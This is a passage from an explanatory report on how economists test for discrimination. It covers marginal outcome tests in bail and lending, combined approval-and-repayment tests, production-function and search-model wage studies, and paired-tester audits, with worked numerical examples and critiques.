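The gaps disappeared when Dobbie and colleagues looked at early default instead of long-run profit, which suggests that the examiners' bonuses, rather than prejudice, explain them. The bonuses depended on how many loans examiners made and how many went into default within the first few months, but the company made most of its money later, when customers topped up their loans. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants who were worth as much in the long run, so examiners protecting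 their bonuses turned away profitable customers. Immigrants also generally saw examiners of their own background, which makes hostility to immigrants a less likely explanation.

If the bonus scheme caused the harm, the examiners held everyone to the same standard of early repayment, and the harm looks closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment. It would look more like disparate treatment if examiners also used nationality or age to predict who would default early. The study shows that conclusions about discrimination depend heavily on choosing the outcome that decision-makers were trying to achieve.

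### What a gap at the margin means

The bookkeeper example from the start of this report helps show which kinds of discrimination a marginal test can detect. The firm hires white applicants whose expected performance is at least 65.

| Employer | Performance of the marginal white hire | Performance of the marginal Black hire |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes hiring Black bookkeepers | 65 | 73 |
| Wrongly believes that Black applicants average 56, not 64 | 65 | 69 |
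| Correctly believes that Black applicants average 56 | 65 | 65 |

The mistaken employer hires Black applicants only if they score at least 74 on the test. It expects a performance of 65 from an applicant at that cutoff and gets 69. The employer in the last row also requires a 74 from Black applicants and only a 66 from white applicants, yet Black and white hires at their respective cutoffs perform equally well. Accurate statistical discrimination therefore passes the outcome test, although it is disparate treatment.

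*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) uses this as the definition of what the test measures. A racial gap in outcomes at the margin rules out a judge who ranks people by accurate predictions and applies the same threshold to everyone, but it cannot distinguish dislike from mistaken beliefs. A researcher can learn more by tracing how marginal outcomes change as a judge becomes more lenient. A judge who predicts accurately releases the safest people first, so each further release should be riskier than the last. If the risk does not rise steadily, dislike alone cannot explain the judge's decisions. If it does, the decisions are consistent with accurate prediction, perhaps with a different threshold for each race, although mistaken beliefs can produce the same pattern.

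Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023) are more sceptical in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. They argue that even if researchers knew marginal outcomes perfectly, whether those outcomes revealed bias would depend on what else the decision-maker cares about. Suppose a lender ignores race, but accepts a default risk of up to 8 percent from new customers and up to 10 percent from existing ones, who bring it other business. If many white existing customers have risks close to 10 percent, while almost all the Black ones have much lower risks, the marginal white applicants will default more often than the marginal Black applicants, and the lender will seem biased against Black people. This can happen even if existing customers make up the same share of both groups.

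For the test to be valid, a judge's rule must have the form

release if expected misconduct ≤ τ(judge, race)

so that the bar τ may differ between judges and between races but not with anything else the researcher cannot see. Economists call this an extended Roy model. If the researcher can see who is an existing customer, comparing new customers only with new customers solves the problem. The model also implies that marginal misconduct must rise as judges become more lenient, which researchers can check. Canay and colleagues think the model may describe loan officers reasonably well, since they have a measurable goal. It is harder to defend for bail judges, who may also consider whether a defendant would lose a job or leave children without care.

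The model in the bail study let the bar vary with such characteristics. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang replied to Canay and colleagues in an unpublished correction that changed their definition of bias. The new definition compares the bar for a judge's marginal white defendant with the bar for the marginal Black defendant. These two defendants may differ in much besides race. Hull defends the test without the extended Roy model, but uses a definition that would count the lender that favours existing customers as biased, because it does not rank people by default risk alone. The disagreement is therefore largely about what to call bias. The definition of Canay and colleagues seems more useful for deciding whether race changed a decision, because it compares people who are alike in other respects.

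Hull also describes a case in which a marginal test misses unequal treatment. In a study of Texas traffic stops by Benjamin Feigenberg and Conrad Miller, the typical state trooper seemed to choose whom to search almost at random but searched minority drivers more often, and marginal searches succeeded about equally often for each race. The lender that rejects 28 Black applicants with a score of 620 would pass the test for the same reason, since the loans it makes at that score still default 8 percent of the time.

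The discrimination that marginal tests leave out can be substantial. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) compared release rates in New York City for white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They attributed two-thirds of the overall gap to what they call disparate impact, and found evidence that both racial bias and statistical discrimination contributed to it. In an earlier version, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2020), they concluded that a decision-maker who passes an outcome test may still be violating US anti-discrimination law.

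### When the decision-maker's estimates are wrong

Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, argue that comparing averages can fail even when the two groups are identical. They study US disability benefits, where the outcome is whether rejected applicants go on to work. If evaluators demand stronger evidence of disability from women, more of the women they reject should be truly disabled, and fewer should work.

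In one numerical example, half of the women and half of the men are disabled. The evaluator rejects women whose estimated chance of being disabled is below 50 percent, but rejects men only if theirs is below 41 percent. The evaluator therefore rejects 67 percent of women and 53 percent of men. Yet 57 percent of the rejected applicants of each sex are fit to work, so the outcome test detects no discrimination.

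This result depends on the evaluator's estimates being very inaccurate. With the distributions Low and Pistaferri chose, applicants to whom the evaluator gives a 10 percent chance of being disabled are disabled about 58 percent of the time. If the estimates were accurate, as their model assumes, raising the threshold for women would add rejected applicants who were more likely to be disabled than any already rejected. The disabled share of rejected women would then have to rise, and the test would work. The example is better read as a warning about inaccurate evaluators than as a new flaw in the test when evaluators are accurate.

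Their other warning, that the outcome may depend on other people's discrimination, applies more widely. If employers avoid hiring women, fewer rejected women will work, and a fair benefits office will look biased. In the bail studies, police may watch released Black defendants more closely and so record more of their offences, which would hide any bias by judges.

Low and Pistaferri base their own estimate not on later outcomes but on a survey in which applicants reported whether a health problem prevented them from working. They linked the survey to official records of who received benefits. The office had rejected 65 percent of women and 54 percent of men at the first stage. Low and Pistaferri used the health and work information available to evaluators to estimate each applicant's chance of being disabled. They found that the chance required for acceptance was 0.12 higher for women, on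 a scale from 0 to 1, and they call this taste-based discrimination. That interpretation requires that the survey answers measure disability well and that evaluators knew little that the researchers did not. The second condition is more plausible here than in most settings, because evaluators at this stage work from documents and do not meet the applicants.

### Combining approval rates with repayment rates

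Few lenders or police forces assign cases at random and record who decided each one. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) proposed a threshold test for ordinary records, which estimates each group's distribution of risk and the decision threshold applied to that group at the same time. An analysis of 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina showed that infra-marginality makes outcome tests misleading in practice as well as in theory. However, the threshold test has to assume a shape for the distribution of risk, and its results can change with that assumption.

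Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, compare both approval rates and repayment rates across groups, without adjusting either for anything. If a lender approves a group less often and the group's borrowers repay more often, they conclude that the lender held that group to a higher standard. If only one of these conditions holds, the result is inconclusive.

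To state their theorem, let *R* be an applicant's chance of repaying, given everything the loan officer knows, and suppose the officer approves members of group *g* when *R* is at least *t*(*g*). Group 1 is the group that may face discrimination. If

1. Pr(approved | group 1) < Pr(approved | group 0), with some approvals in group 1, and
2. Pr(repays | approved, group 1) > Pr(repays | approved, group 0),

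then *t*(1) > *t*(0), provided that the two groups' risks satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property. This means that the ratio of group 1 applicants to group 0 applicants only rises, or only falls, as the chance of repayment increases. The applicants in the three-score example satisfy it. There are 2 Black applicants for every white one at 580, 1.33 at 620 and 0.4 at 700, so the ratio only falls.

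The property makes one group safer than the other in a strong sense. Wherever a lender sets a common bar, the safer group will have the higher approval rate, and its approved members will repay more often. Now suppose the lender's bar for group 1 is the same as for group 0, or lower:

- If group 1 is the safer group, the lender would approve it at least as often as group 0 under a common bar. A lower bar for group 1 can only raise its approval rate, so condition 1 is false.
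- If group 1 is the riskier group, its borrowers would repay no more often than group 0's under a common bar. A lower bar lets in still riskier borrowers, so condition 2 is false.

Both conditions can hold at once only if group 1 faces a higher standard for acceptance. A researcher doesn't need to know which group is safer, because at least one of the two comparisons must correctly show which group faces the higher standard.

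When the three-score lender applies the same bar to everyone, it approves Black applicants less often, but those it approves default more often, so the result is inconclusive, as it should be. If it requires a score of 700 from Black applicants and 620 from white ones, it approves 20 percent of Black applicants, of whom 2 percent default, and 80 percent of white applicants, of whom 4.25 percent default. The lower approval rate and the lower default rate both point to discrimination against Black applicants. If the lender instead arbitrarily rejects some of the 40 Black applicants with a score of 620, the result stays inconclusive until it rejects more than 28 of them. The method rarely produces a false finding of discrimination but can easily miss real discrimination, especially when the groups differ greatly in risk.

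The assumption can fail when one group is easier to judge than the other. In a preprint, Gaebler and Goel (2024) describe a lender that approves applicants from either group if they have at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It approves 50 percent of one group, of whom 62 percent repay, and 38 percent of the other, of whom 67 percent repay. The second group's lower approval rate and higher repayment rate both wrongly suggest discrimination against it, when the lender can simply sort its applicants more clearly into good and bad risks. The same problem arises with Aigner and Cain's employer, whose test is less informative about Black applicants. If the employer hires most applicants, white applicants will be hired less often and those hired will perform better, so a researcher will wrongly find discrimination against white people.

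Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption with data from an online lender, bail decisions, police searches and law school admissions. In each case, the ratio between the groups rose or fell fairly steadily with estimated risk. They could observe repayment only for people who had received loans, so the lending check is approximate. They then used the estimated risks to simulate lenders and other decision-makers with many combinations of bars. When the combined test gave a definite result, it was nearly always correct. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-maker had favoured. These simulations are good evidence about the method, but not about whether the online lender discriminated.

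Gaebler and Goel examined real search decisions by 56 California law enforcement agencies, which made 2.8 million stops in 2022. Because a search is a burden, discrimination here means applying a lower standard for searching a group, so that officers search its members more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. The combined test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have implied that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people compared with Black people.

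Gaebler and Goel could not check their assumption in these records, because officers had recorded many details only when they made a search. They rely on the fact that it roughly held in the other police data. The results also don't cover officers' decisions about whom to stop, or measure how large the difference in standards was.

*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which adapts the combined test to peer review, adjusts for review scores by comparing acceptance rates among submissions with the same scores. It also uses later measures of success that may differ from what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. The paper therefore describes its design as inspired by the combined test and does not claim the theorem's full guarantee.

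Adjustment would also change what the California figures measure. Suppose officers search people more readily in neighbourhoods where many Black people live, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An agency-wide comparison could show a lower bar for searching Black people, while a comparison within neighbourhoods would show no difference. Gaebler and Goel count the agency-wide difference as discrimination whether or not anyone intended it. But an officer might have searched the same person in the same place whatever that person's race, so this kind of double standard does not establish disparate treatment.

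## Economic models fitted to wages and productivity

Outcome tests are hard to run on pay because few employers measure what each worker contributes, whereas banks keep records of loan repayment. Economists who study wages often use structural tests instead, in which they model how employers choose workers and estimate the amount of prejudice that best fits the data. The threshold test for loans and police searches is also structural. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark 2011) developed a structural correction for experiments with fictitious applicants.

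Most of this work starts from Becker's prejudiced employer, who tries to make

profit − *d* × number of Black employees

as large as possible. Here *d* is the employer's dislike expressed in money, and it is the parameter that a structural study sets out to estimate. An employer whose *d* is $3 an hour will pay at most $17 to a Black worker who adds $20 an hour to the firm's output.

### Comparing pay with output

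If competition pushes everyone else's pay up to what they produce, the gap between a group's output and its pay reveals *d*. Nobody records what one person on a production line contributes, but researchers can compare plants that employ many women with plants that employ few. Hellerstein and Neumark (2004), in *Production Function and Wage Equation Estimation with Heterogeneous Labor*, did this by matching answers to the 1990 US census to the manufacturing plants where people worked. In simplified form, they fitted two equations together:

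log output = constant + α log capital + β log materials + γ log(men + φ × women)

log wage bill = constant + log(men + λ × women)

φ is a woman's productivity as a share of a man's, and λ is her pay as a share of his. The full equations make similar allowances for race, age, education, marriage and occupation. In a competitive market without prejudice, φ should equal λ.

Women's estimated productivity was 0.87 of men's (φ), and their estimated pay was 0.62 of men's (λ). On these estimates, a plant with 50 men and 50 women would produce about 3 percent less than a plant with 100 men and the same machines and materials, but its wage bill would be 19 percent lower. If women's relative productivity were as low as their relative pay, the mixed plant would produce about 8 percent less.

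The conclusion therefore depends on distinguishing a 3 percent shortfall in output from an 8 percent one. If better managers or newer machines that the data missed raised the second plant's output by 5 or 6 percent, the estimate of φ would be too high and the method would falsely indicate discrimination. Hellerstein and Neumark argue that unrecorded differences should distort φ and λ alike. This argument is good for differences in workers' skill, which would affect both output and pay, but weaker for differences between plants, because a well-managed plant in a competitive market doesn't have to pay more than its neighbours.

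The estimate of φ also depends on the production function. A more flexible function lowered φ to 0.79, still well above λ. With that estimate, lower productivity accounts for more than half of the 38 percent pay gap, compared with about a third with the first function.

A gap between pay and output can have causes other than prejudice. In the same data, workers with some college education produced 57 percent more than other workers but earned only 36 percent more, which Hellerstein and Neumark found puzzling. Workers aged 55 and over produced less than young workers but earned more, perhaps because firms hold back some pay until late in a career to encourage people to stay.

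The study found no evidence of wage discrimination against Black workers. Their pay matched that of similar white workers, and their productivity was slightly but not significantly lower. But the racial pay gap was much smaller in manufacturing than in the rest of the economy, and the method excludes anyone the plants refused to hire.

*Wages, Productivity, and Worker Characteristics* (1999) had also found, with a smaller US data set, that lower productivity mostly did not explain women's lower pay. *What Drives the Gender Wage Gap?* (Sin, Stillman and Fabling, 2017) reached a similar conclusion from a decade of New Zealand records. But studies using this method do not always find that women are underpaid. *Wage Discrimination, Segregation, and Sex Differences in Wages and Productivity* (Hellerstein and Neumark, 1998) found no pay gap between men and women within Israeli plants, although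 women there seemed to be less productive.

### The employer who sets the gap

Becker's model has a surprising implication for a whole market. Suppose ten employers of equal size compete for workers who are all equally productive.

| Employers | Cost of prejudice (*d*) per hour |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | $0 |
| 4 | $2 |
| 5 | $3 |
| 6 to 10 | $10 |

If Black people make up 25 percent of the workforce, the three unprejudiced employers have room for all of them. These employers also need some white workers, so they must pay both groups the same, and the wage gap is zero even though the average *d* is $5.50. If the Black share rises to 35 percent, some Black workers must work for employer 4, who will hire them only if they are paid $2 less than white workers. Competition then makes the gap $2 across the market. Employer 4 is the marginal employer, the most prejudiced one who employs Black workers,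 so doubling the prejudice of employers 6 to 10 would not change the wage gap.

Charles and Guryan (2007), in *Prejudice and The Economics of Discrimination*, tested these predictions by measuring prejudice directly. They used a national survey that had asked white Americans since 1972 about topics such as interracial marriage and voting for a Black president. They left out questions about government help for Black people because someone might oppose such help without racial hostility. To approximate the marginal employer, they ranked each state's white respondents from least to most prejudiced. In a state whose workforce was 10 percent Black, they took the respondent a tenth of the way up the ranking.

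They then compared about 45 states, using men's wages from 1977 to 2002 and adjusting for education and experience. The racial wage gap was significantly related to marginal prejudice but not to average prejudice. When marginal prejudice was higher by a typical difference between states, Black wages were about 3 percent lower relative to white wages, nearly a quarter of the average adjusted gap. Prejudice at the 10th percentile was associated with the gap, while prejudice at the median and the 90th percentile was not. Black wages were also lower relative to white wages where Black people made up more of the workforce. The published version, *Prejudice and Wages* (2008), attributes about a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice.

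This pattern is harder to explain away than a simple correlation between prejudice and low pay. Welfare spending per Black resident, which depends on politics rather than the labour market, was related only to prejudice at the 90th percentile. But the causal reading assumes that Black workers' unrecorded skills are no worse in states where the least prejudiced white people are more prejudiced than their counterparts elsewhere. If prejudice had led those states to run worse schools for Black children, part of the estimated effect would come from schooling rather than employers. Adjusting for test scores and, within the South, for class sizes barely changed the results. This gives the causal reading some support, though neither measure captures everything that employers value.

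In *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), James Heckman used Becker's reasoning to criticise experiments that send applicants to a sample of employers. These experiments measure discrimination at the average firm, but the marginal firm determines discrimination in the market. In his example, where 25 percent of the workforce is Black, an experimenter would find seven out of ten employers unwilling to hire Black applicants at the going wage, even though Black and white workers earned the same. Prejudice at the average firm therefore need not set the wage gap. Equal wages also do not show that employers treat applicants equally, since each of those seven employers would be committing disparate treatment.

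### When finding a job takes time

Heckman's point is strongest if Black workers can easily find unprejudiced employers. In a model by the economist Dan Black, job search is costly, and minority workers earn less whenever any employers are prejudiced, even though only unprejudiced firms hire them. Unprejudiced employers can offer minority workers less because a worker who rejects an offer has to keep searching, and some of the employers they approach will refuse to hire them.

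When a minority makes up more of the workforce, its wages fall in Becker's model and rise in Dan Black's. Charles and Guryan found lower Black wages in states with larger Black populations, which favours Becker's model. The finding held when they used only the variation in today's Black population shares that the states' 1920 shares predicted. This check is useful but not decisive, because a state's racial make-up in 1920 may be related to its later wages in other ways.

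Search models also offer a way to estimate prejudice from ordinary surveys of wages and unemployment. In one common version, a worker and an employer who meet split the gains from working together:

wage = fallback + ½ × (output − *d* − fallback)

The fallback is what the worker can expect if they keep searching. Suppose half of employers dislike hiring women, with a *d* of $6 an hour.

| | Output | Fallback | *d* | Wage |
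|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | $30 | $14 | $0 | $22 |
| Woman, unprejudiced employer | $30 | $12 | $0 | $21 |
| Woman, prejudiced employer | $30 | $12 | $6 | $18 |

The woman's fallback is worse because some of the employers she might meet later are prejudiced, so even an unprejudiced employer pays her $1 less than an equally productive man. Prejudice also prolongs unemployment. An unprejudiced employer would hire a woman who could produce $17, since this exceeds her fallback of $12, but a prejudiced one would value her work at only $11 and turn her away.

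Researchers use the shape of the wage distribution as well as its average to separate prejudice from differences in skill. If women were less productive, their wages would be lower at every employer. If half of employers were prejudiced, some women's wages would fall a lot and others' a little, which would widen the wage gaps between equally able women. If women were just as productive but received fewer job offers, they would spend longer unemployed, and their pay would fall only because they had worse alternatives to fall back on. Researchers look for the combination of productivity, job offers and prejudice that best reproduces the observed wages and unemployment spells.

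*Discrimination and Skill Differences in an Equilibrium Search Model* (Bowlus and Eckstein, 2002) fitted a model with these three elements to Black and white high-school graduates. It estimated that Black workers were 3.3 percent less productive than white workers, and that prejudiced employers' dislike of hiring them was equivalent to losing 31 percent of a white worker's output. *Gender Discrimination Estimation in a Search Model with Matching and Bargaining* (Flabbi, 2010) estimated that half of US employers were prejudiced against women and that women were on average 6.5 percent less productive than men. Prejudice could explain about two-thirds of the difference in earnings between men and women.

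These figures look more precise than they are, because nobody observes the output of each match. Flabbi has to assume a particular distribution of output across matches, and the model attributes departures from that shape in women's wages to prejudice. If many women took lower-paid jobs with flexible hours, their wages might spread out in much the same way, and the estimate of prejudice could reflect those choices rather than employers' dislike. The estimate of *d* can also include the effect of employers' mistaken beliefs about women.

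Changing the model can alter the results considerably. A 1998 draft by Bowlus and Eckstein put the productivity difference at 9 percent, nearly three times the published figure, although its estimate of employers' dislike was similar, at a third of white productivity. *Gender Wage Differentials in Italy* found that the roles of search, productivity and discrimination depended on how the researcher specified and estimated the model. Flabbi's estimate of two-thirds matches the share that Hellerstein and Neumark's first production function left unexplained by productivity. Because the two studies make different assumptions, the match modestly supports the view that lower productivity explains only part of women's lower pay, but it is not good evidence for the exact share.

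### Testing the whole distribution of wages

Deb and Renou (2022), in *Which Wage Distributions Are Consistent with Statistical Discrimination?*, do not assume a particular shape. They ask whether two groups' wages could have come from employers who dislike neither group. In their model, the groups are equally productive on average, but employers may have better information about one of them. Employers estimate each worker's productivity and pay more to workers with higher estimates, using the same pay scale for both groups.

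A wage gap can still arise. This example adapts one of theirs, with 12 workers in each group:

| Expected output per hour | Wage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $10 | 4 workers | 2 workers |
| $18 | $15 | 1 worker | 4 workers |
| $30 | $20 | 7 workers | 6 workers |

Expected output averages $23 in both groups, but average pay is $16.25 in group A and $16.67 in group B. The same pay scale applies to everyone, and the gap arises because pay does not rise in proportion to output.

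Now suppose that four workers in group A earn each of the three wages, while group B's wages stay the same. At every wage level, the share of workers earning that much or less is no larger in group B than in group A. This is called first-order stochastic dominance. If both groups are paid on the same scale, and that scale rewards higher expected output, group B must have the higher average expected output. That contradicts the assumption that the groups are equally productive, so differences in employers' information cannot explain the wages. Deb and Renou also prove that if neither distribution dominates the other, statistical discrimination could have produced both, and so could employers who do not discriminate at all.

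The test can provide evidence of dislike but can never rule it out, because Deb and Renou also show that taste-based discrimination could produce any pair of wage distributions. They extend the test to groups whose average productivity differs by up to a chosen amount, assuming that an extra dollar of output raises pay by at most a dollar. The test then rejects statistical discrimination only if one distribution dominates and the average wage gap exceeds that amount. In the altered example the gap is $1.67 an hour, so a researcher who allowed for a productivity difference of $2 could no longer infer dislike.

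In US data, one group's wages are often higher than another's throughout the distribution, a pattern called dominance. In 2019, Black workers earned 91 percent as much as white workers at the 10th percentile, 76 percent at the median and 65 percent at the 95th percentile. These raw gaps may reflect differences in education and occupation, so *Statistical Discrimination and the Distribution of Wages* (Bharadwaj, Deb and Renou, 2024) compares Black men's wages with what these men would have earned if employers had paid them like white men with the same recorded characteristics. Their actual wages were still lower throughout the distribution in several broad occupational groups, which Bharadwaj and colleagues interpret as evidence of taste-based discrimination.

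Their interpretation requires that Black men be at least as productive on average as white men with the same recorded characteristics. To make this assumption more credible, they compared Black men who had two years of college with white men in the same occupation who had only finished high school, and the white men's wages still dominated. The comparison is demanding, but someone with two years of college who works alongside high-school graduates may be less productive than his education suggests. A separate check that adjusted for past wages gave the same result.

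The test also classifies some discrimination as taste-based when employers do not dislike Black workers. Deb and Renou classify a false belief that Black workers are less productive on average as taste-based discrimination, which is the confusion Bohren and colleagues warn about. Employers might also pay workers less when unsure of their ability, as in one version of Aigner and Cain's model. Employers who know less about Black applicants could then pay them less throughout the wage distribution without disliking them or underestimating their average ability. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that if pay could depend on uncertainty in this way, their model could explain any pair of wage distributions, so the test would detect nothing.

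## Sending matched pairs of people

The tests described so far use decisions about real applicants, who may differ in ways the data don't record. In an in-person audit, researchers instead send matched pairs of trained people, called testers, to apply. If one tester is Black and the other white, each one's result stands in for the other's missing potential outcome.

W. W. Daniel's *Racial Discrimination in England* (1968) describes how the research institute Political and Economic Planning sent out testers in Britain in 1966 and 1967. The institute used a white English person, a white Hungarian immigrant and a West Indian immigrant so it could separate hostility to skin colour from hostility to foreigners. Pager's *The Use of Field Experiments for Studies of Employment Discrimination* (2007) traces the US method to housing audits by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in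 the 1970s.

### From recruitment to the recorded result

Much of the work comes before the first visit. Pager reports that researchers often interview 80 to 100 people for each tester they hire. They match partners on age, height and weight, and on looks, articulateness and manner, which are harder to measure. Outsiders can help judge how alike two people seem. The researchers then write fictitious work histories of equal quality, and ideally let both partners use each history in turn, so that a slightly better résumé doesn't always help the same person.

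Testers rehearse until they answer likely questions in similar ways. Training can include filmed mock interviews and practice visits to real employers. During the study, the two testers in a pair visit each employer separately and ask about the same job. Each fills in a form right afterward and writes an account of the conversation. A supervisor talks to the testers every day and cancels any test that went wrong, for example because a tester ran into an acquaintance. For each remaining pair, the researchers record whether each tester received a callback or a job offer.

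### Counting the pairs

Suppose 100 pairs apply for jobs, each pair to a different employer.

| | Black tester gets an offer | Black tester gets no offer |
|---|---|---|
| White tester gets an offer | 20 pairs | 18 pairs |
| White tester gets no offer | 6 pairs | 56 pairs |

The gross difference is the share of pairs in which the employer favoured the white tester, here 18 percent. The net difference is that share minus the share in which the employer favoured the Black tester, here 12 percentage points. This is also the gap between the 38 offers to white testers and the 26 to Black testers.

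The gross difference can exaggerate discrimination, because an employer with no racial preference will sometimes treat two people differently, for example because a different manager is on duty. Suppose employers favour the white tester in 18 pairs and the Black tester in 6. If such accidents account for 6 pairs in each direction, race decided the other 12, and the net difference is right. But if 3 of the 6 employers who favoured the Black tester did so because of race, accidents explain only 3 pairs in each direction. Race then decided 18 pairs, 15 against the Black tester and 3 against the white one, so the net difference of 12 understates how often race mattered.

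The 76 pairs whom employers treated alike add equally to both testers' totals, so they don't help to show which group employers favour. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, in which one tester received an offer and the other did not. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. With *b* pairs favouring the white tester and *c* favouring the Black tester, the test statistic is

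(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 1.4 percent of the time, or 2.3 percent by an exact calculation, which is safer with so few pairs. If the same 12-point difference had come from 31 pairs against 19, the statistic would be 2.9, and chance would produce a value that large about 9 percent of the time.

### Hiring audits

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, ran the best-known early hiring audits. Margery Turner, Michael Fix and Raymond Struyk reported in 1991 on 476 audits in Chicago and Washington, in which pairs of young men, one white and one Black, applied for entry-level jobs. In 15 percent of audits only the white tester received an offer, and in 5 percent only the Black tester did, a net difference of 10 percentage points. The difference was significantly larger in Washington than in Chicago.

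Pager lists this result as a ratio of 3 to 1, which compares only the discordant pairs. The invented table has the same ratio for discordant pairs (18 to 6), but its ratio for all offers is only about 1.5 to 1 (38 to 26), so ratios from different audits are not always comparable.

In *Sex Discrimination in Restaurant Hiring*, Neumark, Bank and Van Nort (1996) sent matched men and women to apply for jobs waiting tables in Philadelphia. An earlier version (Neumark, Bank and Van Nort, 1995) reports that 130 applications to 65 restaurants led to 54 interviews and 39 offers. In expensive restaurants, where the pay is better, a woman's chance of an interview was about 35 percentage points lower than a man's, and her chance of an offer was about 40 points lower. Neumark and colleagues found evidence that customers' preferences were part of the reason. Turning women away to please customers is disparate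 treatment even if the employer doesn't dislike women.

Devah Pager's *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003) covers 350 employers in Milwaukee. A pair of white men and a pair of Black men approached separate sets of employers. In each pair, one man said he had served a prison sentence for a drug offence, and the partners took turns in this role.

| Share of applications that led to a callback | No criminal record | Criminal record |
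|---|---|---|
| White testers | 34% | 17% |
| Black testers | 14% | 5% |

White men with a criminal record did at least as well as Black men without one. The design measures the effect of a record better than the effect of race. The partners in each pair took turns presenting a record, which evened out any difference in charm between them. They could not alternate race in the same way, so differences between the white and Black testers could affect the racial comparison. That comparison also assumes that the employers the white pair approached were no more willing to call people back than those the Black pair approached. But an audit by Pager and Bruce Western in New York also found a large racial gap, with white men twice as likely as Black men to receive a callback or an offer.

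### Paired tests of lenders

Loan records do not include people who ask about a loan and leave discouraged, but testers can observe how a bank treats people at that stage. The CFPB and the Justice Department used paired tests as evidence in a 2016 complaint against BancorpSouth Bank. The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) describes the most recent federal test of lenders, which the same two agencies ran.

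In 2023, 50 pairs of testers visited 50 branches of 23 large banks in Nassau County, New York, and Fairfax County, Virginia. Each pair consisted of a Black tester and a white tester of the same sex. They posed as owners of similar small businesses and asked about borrowing less than $100,000. Both had good credit, and the Black tester's finances were slightly better, so any effect of the difference should have favoured the Black tester. The testers secretly recorded their visits and answered more than 70 survey questions about each one.

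Bankers discussed products the tester had not asked for, such as credit cards or loans secured on the owner's home, in 59 percent of visits by Black testers and 39 percent of visits by white testers. The CFPB considers these products generally less suitable, though it accepts that some could meet a business's needs. It also scored bankers' encouraging and discouraging behaviour from 0 to 16, with averages of 9.56 for white testers and 8.80 for Black testers. It found no significant difference in how much information bankers requested or how often they followed up. An earlier study of 26 pairs, by Sterling Bone and colleagues, found that banks asked Black testers for more financial information.

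The statistical evidence is weaker than the CFPB's summary suggests. The agency had decided in advance to use one-sided tests, which count only differences that favour white testers. With ordinary two-sided tests, only one of the ten main outcomes, the difference in unrequested products, would remain significant at the 5 percent level. On the encouragement scale, the white tester scored higher in 21 pairs and the Black tester in 15. McNemar's formula gives (21 − 15)² / 36 = 1, a value that chance would often produce, although the formula doesn't account for the size of the differences, which tended to be larger when they favoured white testers.

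The CFPB also reports that 48 survey measures favoured white testers and 10 favoured Black testers, a difference it calls highly significant. That calculation treats the measures as independent. But a tester who meets a brusque banker is likely to give low marks for friendliness, patience and helpfulness, so the 58 measures contain much less information than 58 independent measures would.

In one pair, a banker told the white tester that he qualified for a loan and encouraged him to apply, but told the Black tester, who had a similar business and credit profile, that he did not qualify. The study used only well-qualified borrowers, and earlier research suggests that lenders discriminate more when an applicant is borderline.

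### What only a visit reveals

Studies that use written applications usually end with the employer's reply, but a tester can also attend the interview, receive an offer and hear its terms. In a 1994 study of 149 audits in Washington, Marc Bendick and colleagues found that employers interviewed 48.3 percent of white testers and 39.6 percent of Black testers. They then offered jobs to 46.9 percent of the white testers they had interviewed and 11.3 percent of the Black testers. Overall, about 23 percent of white testers and 4.5 percent of Black testers received offers, a ratio of 5 to 1. A study that stopped at the invitation to interview would have found a ratio of 1.2 to 1.

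Visits also reveal differences in what agents and employers tell people. HUD's 2012 housing study, which the CFPB summarises, used more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Black, Hispanic and Asian testers were generally as likely as white testers to get an appointment and hear about at least one home, but agents told them about fewer homes and showed them fewer. In hiring audits, an employer may steer one tester towards a worse job than the one advertised. In-person audits can also cover jobs such as cashier or labourer, for which an emailed résumé would look odd.

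Testers who go further into the hiring process take up more of the time of employers, who have not agreed to take part. Pager limited her audits to the first stage partly for this reason, and so gave up most of the information that interviews and offers would have provided.

### Testers who know what the study is about

Testers' expectations may also explain Bendick's widening gap. Testers usually know what the study is about, and a Black tester who expects a hostile interview may seem guarded and do worse because of it. According to Neumark, the Urban Institute told testers during training about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States."

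Pager calls this one of the most serious threats to an audit. Rehearsals reduce it, and researchers can check for it by sending testers to employers who are secretly working with the research team. They can also compare the many visits on which a tester only leaves a résumé with those on which the tester talks to the employer. If the testers' behaviour creates the gap, the gap should be larger when they talk to the employer. Finding no increase is reassuring, but an increase is harder to interpret because a prejudiced employer may also react more strongly to meeting someone than to reading a résumé.

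A related problem is that a few people make all the visits. McNemar's test treats discordant pairs of visits as independent, but the Urban Institute's 476 audits of Black and white men came from only ten pairs of testers. If one white tester is more likeable than his partner, that can skew dozens of results in the same direction. Suppose such personal advantages typically change a pair's measured gap by 10 percentage points in either direction. The average across ten pairs of testers would still have a typical error of about 3 points, and the average across two pairs about 7, however many employers they visited. Under this assumption, personality alone is unlikely to explain the Urban Institute's 10-point difference, unless the white testers were systematically more appealing.

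### When matching makes the comparison worse

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that this could happen even when researchers match testers carefully. Neumark sets out the argument with two traits. Suppose an employer values a white applicant at X₁ + X₂ and a Black applicant at X₁ + X₂ + γ, where a negative γ represents discrimination. Researchers match testers on X₁, such as education. They do not match them on X₂, perhaps quickness in conversation, but the employer notices it. The average difference in how the employer values the two testers is then

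γ + (average X₂ of Black testers − average X₂ of white testers)

The term in brackets is bias. It can be larger than the bias from sending pairs whom nobody has matched, as in this invented example:

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average X₁ | 40 | 30 |
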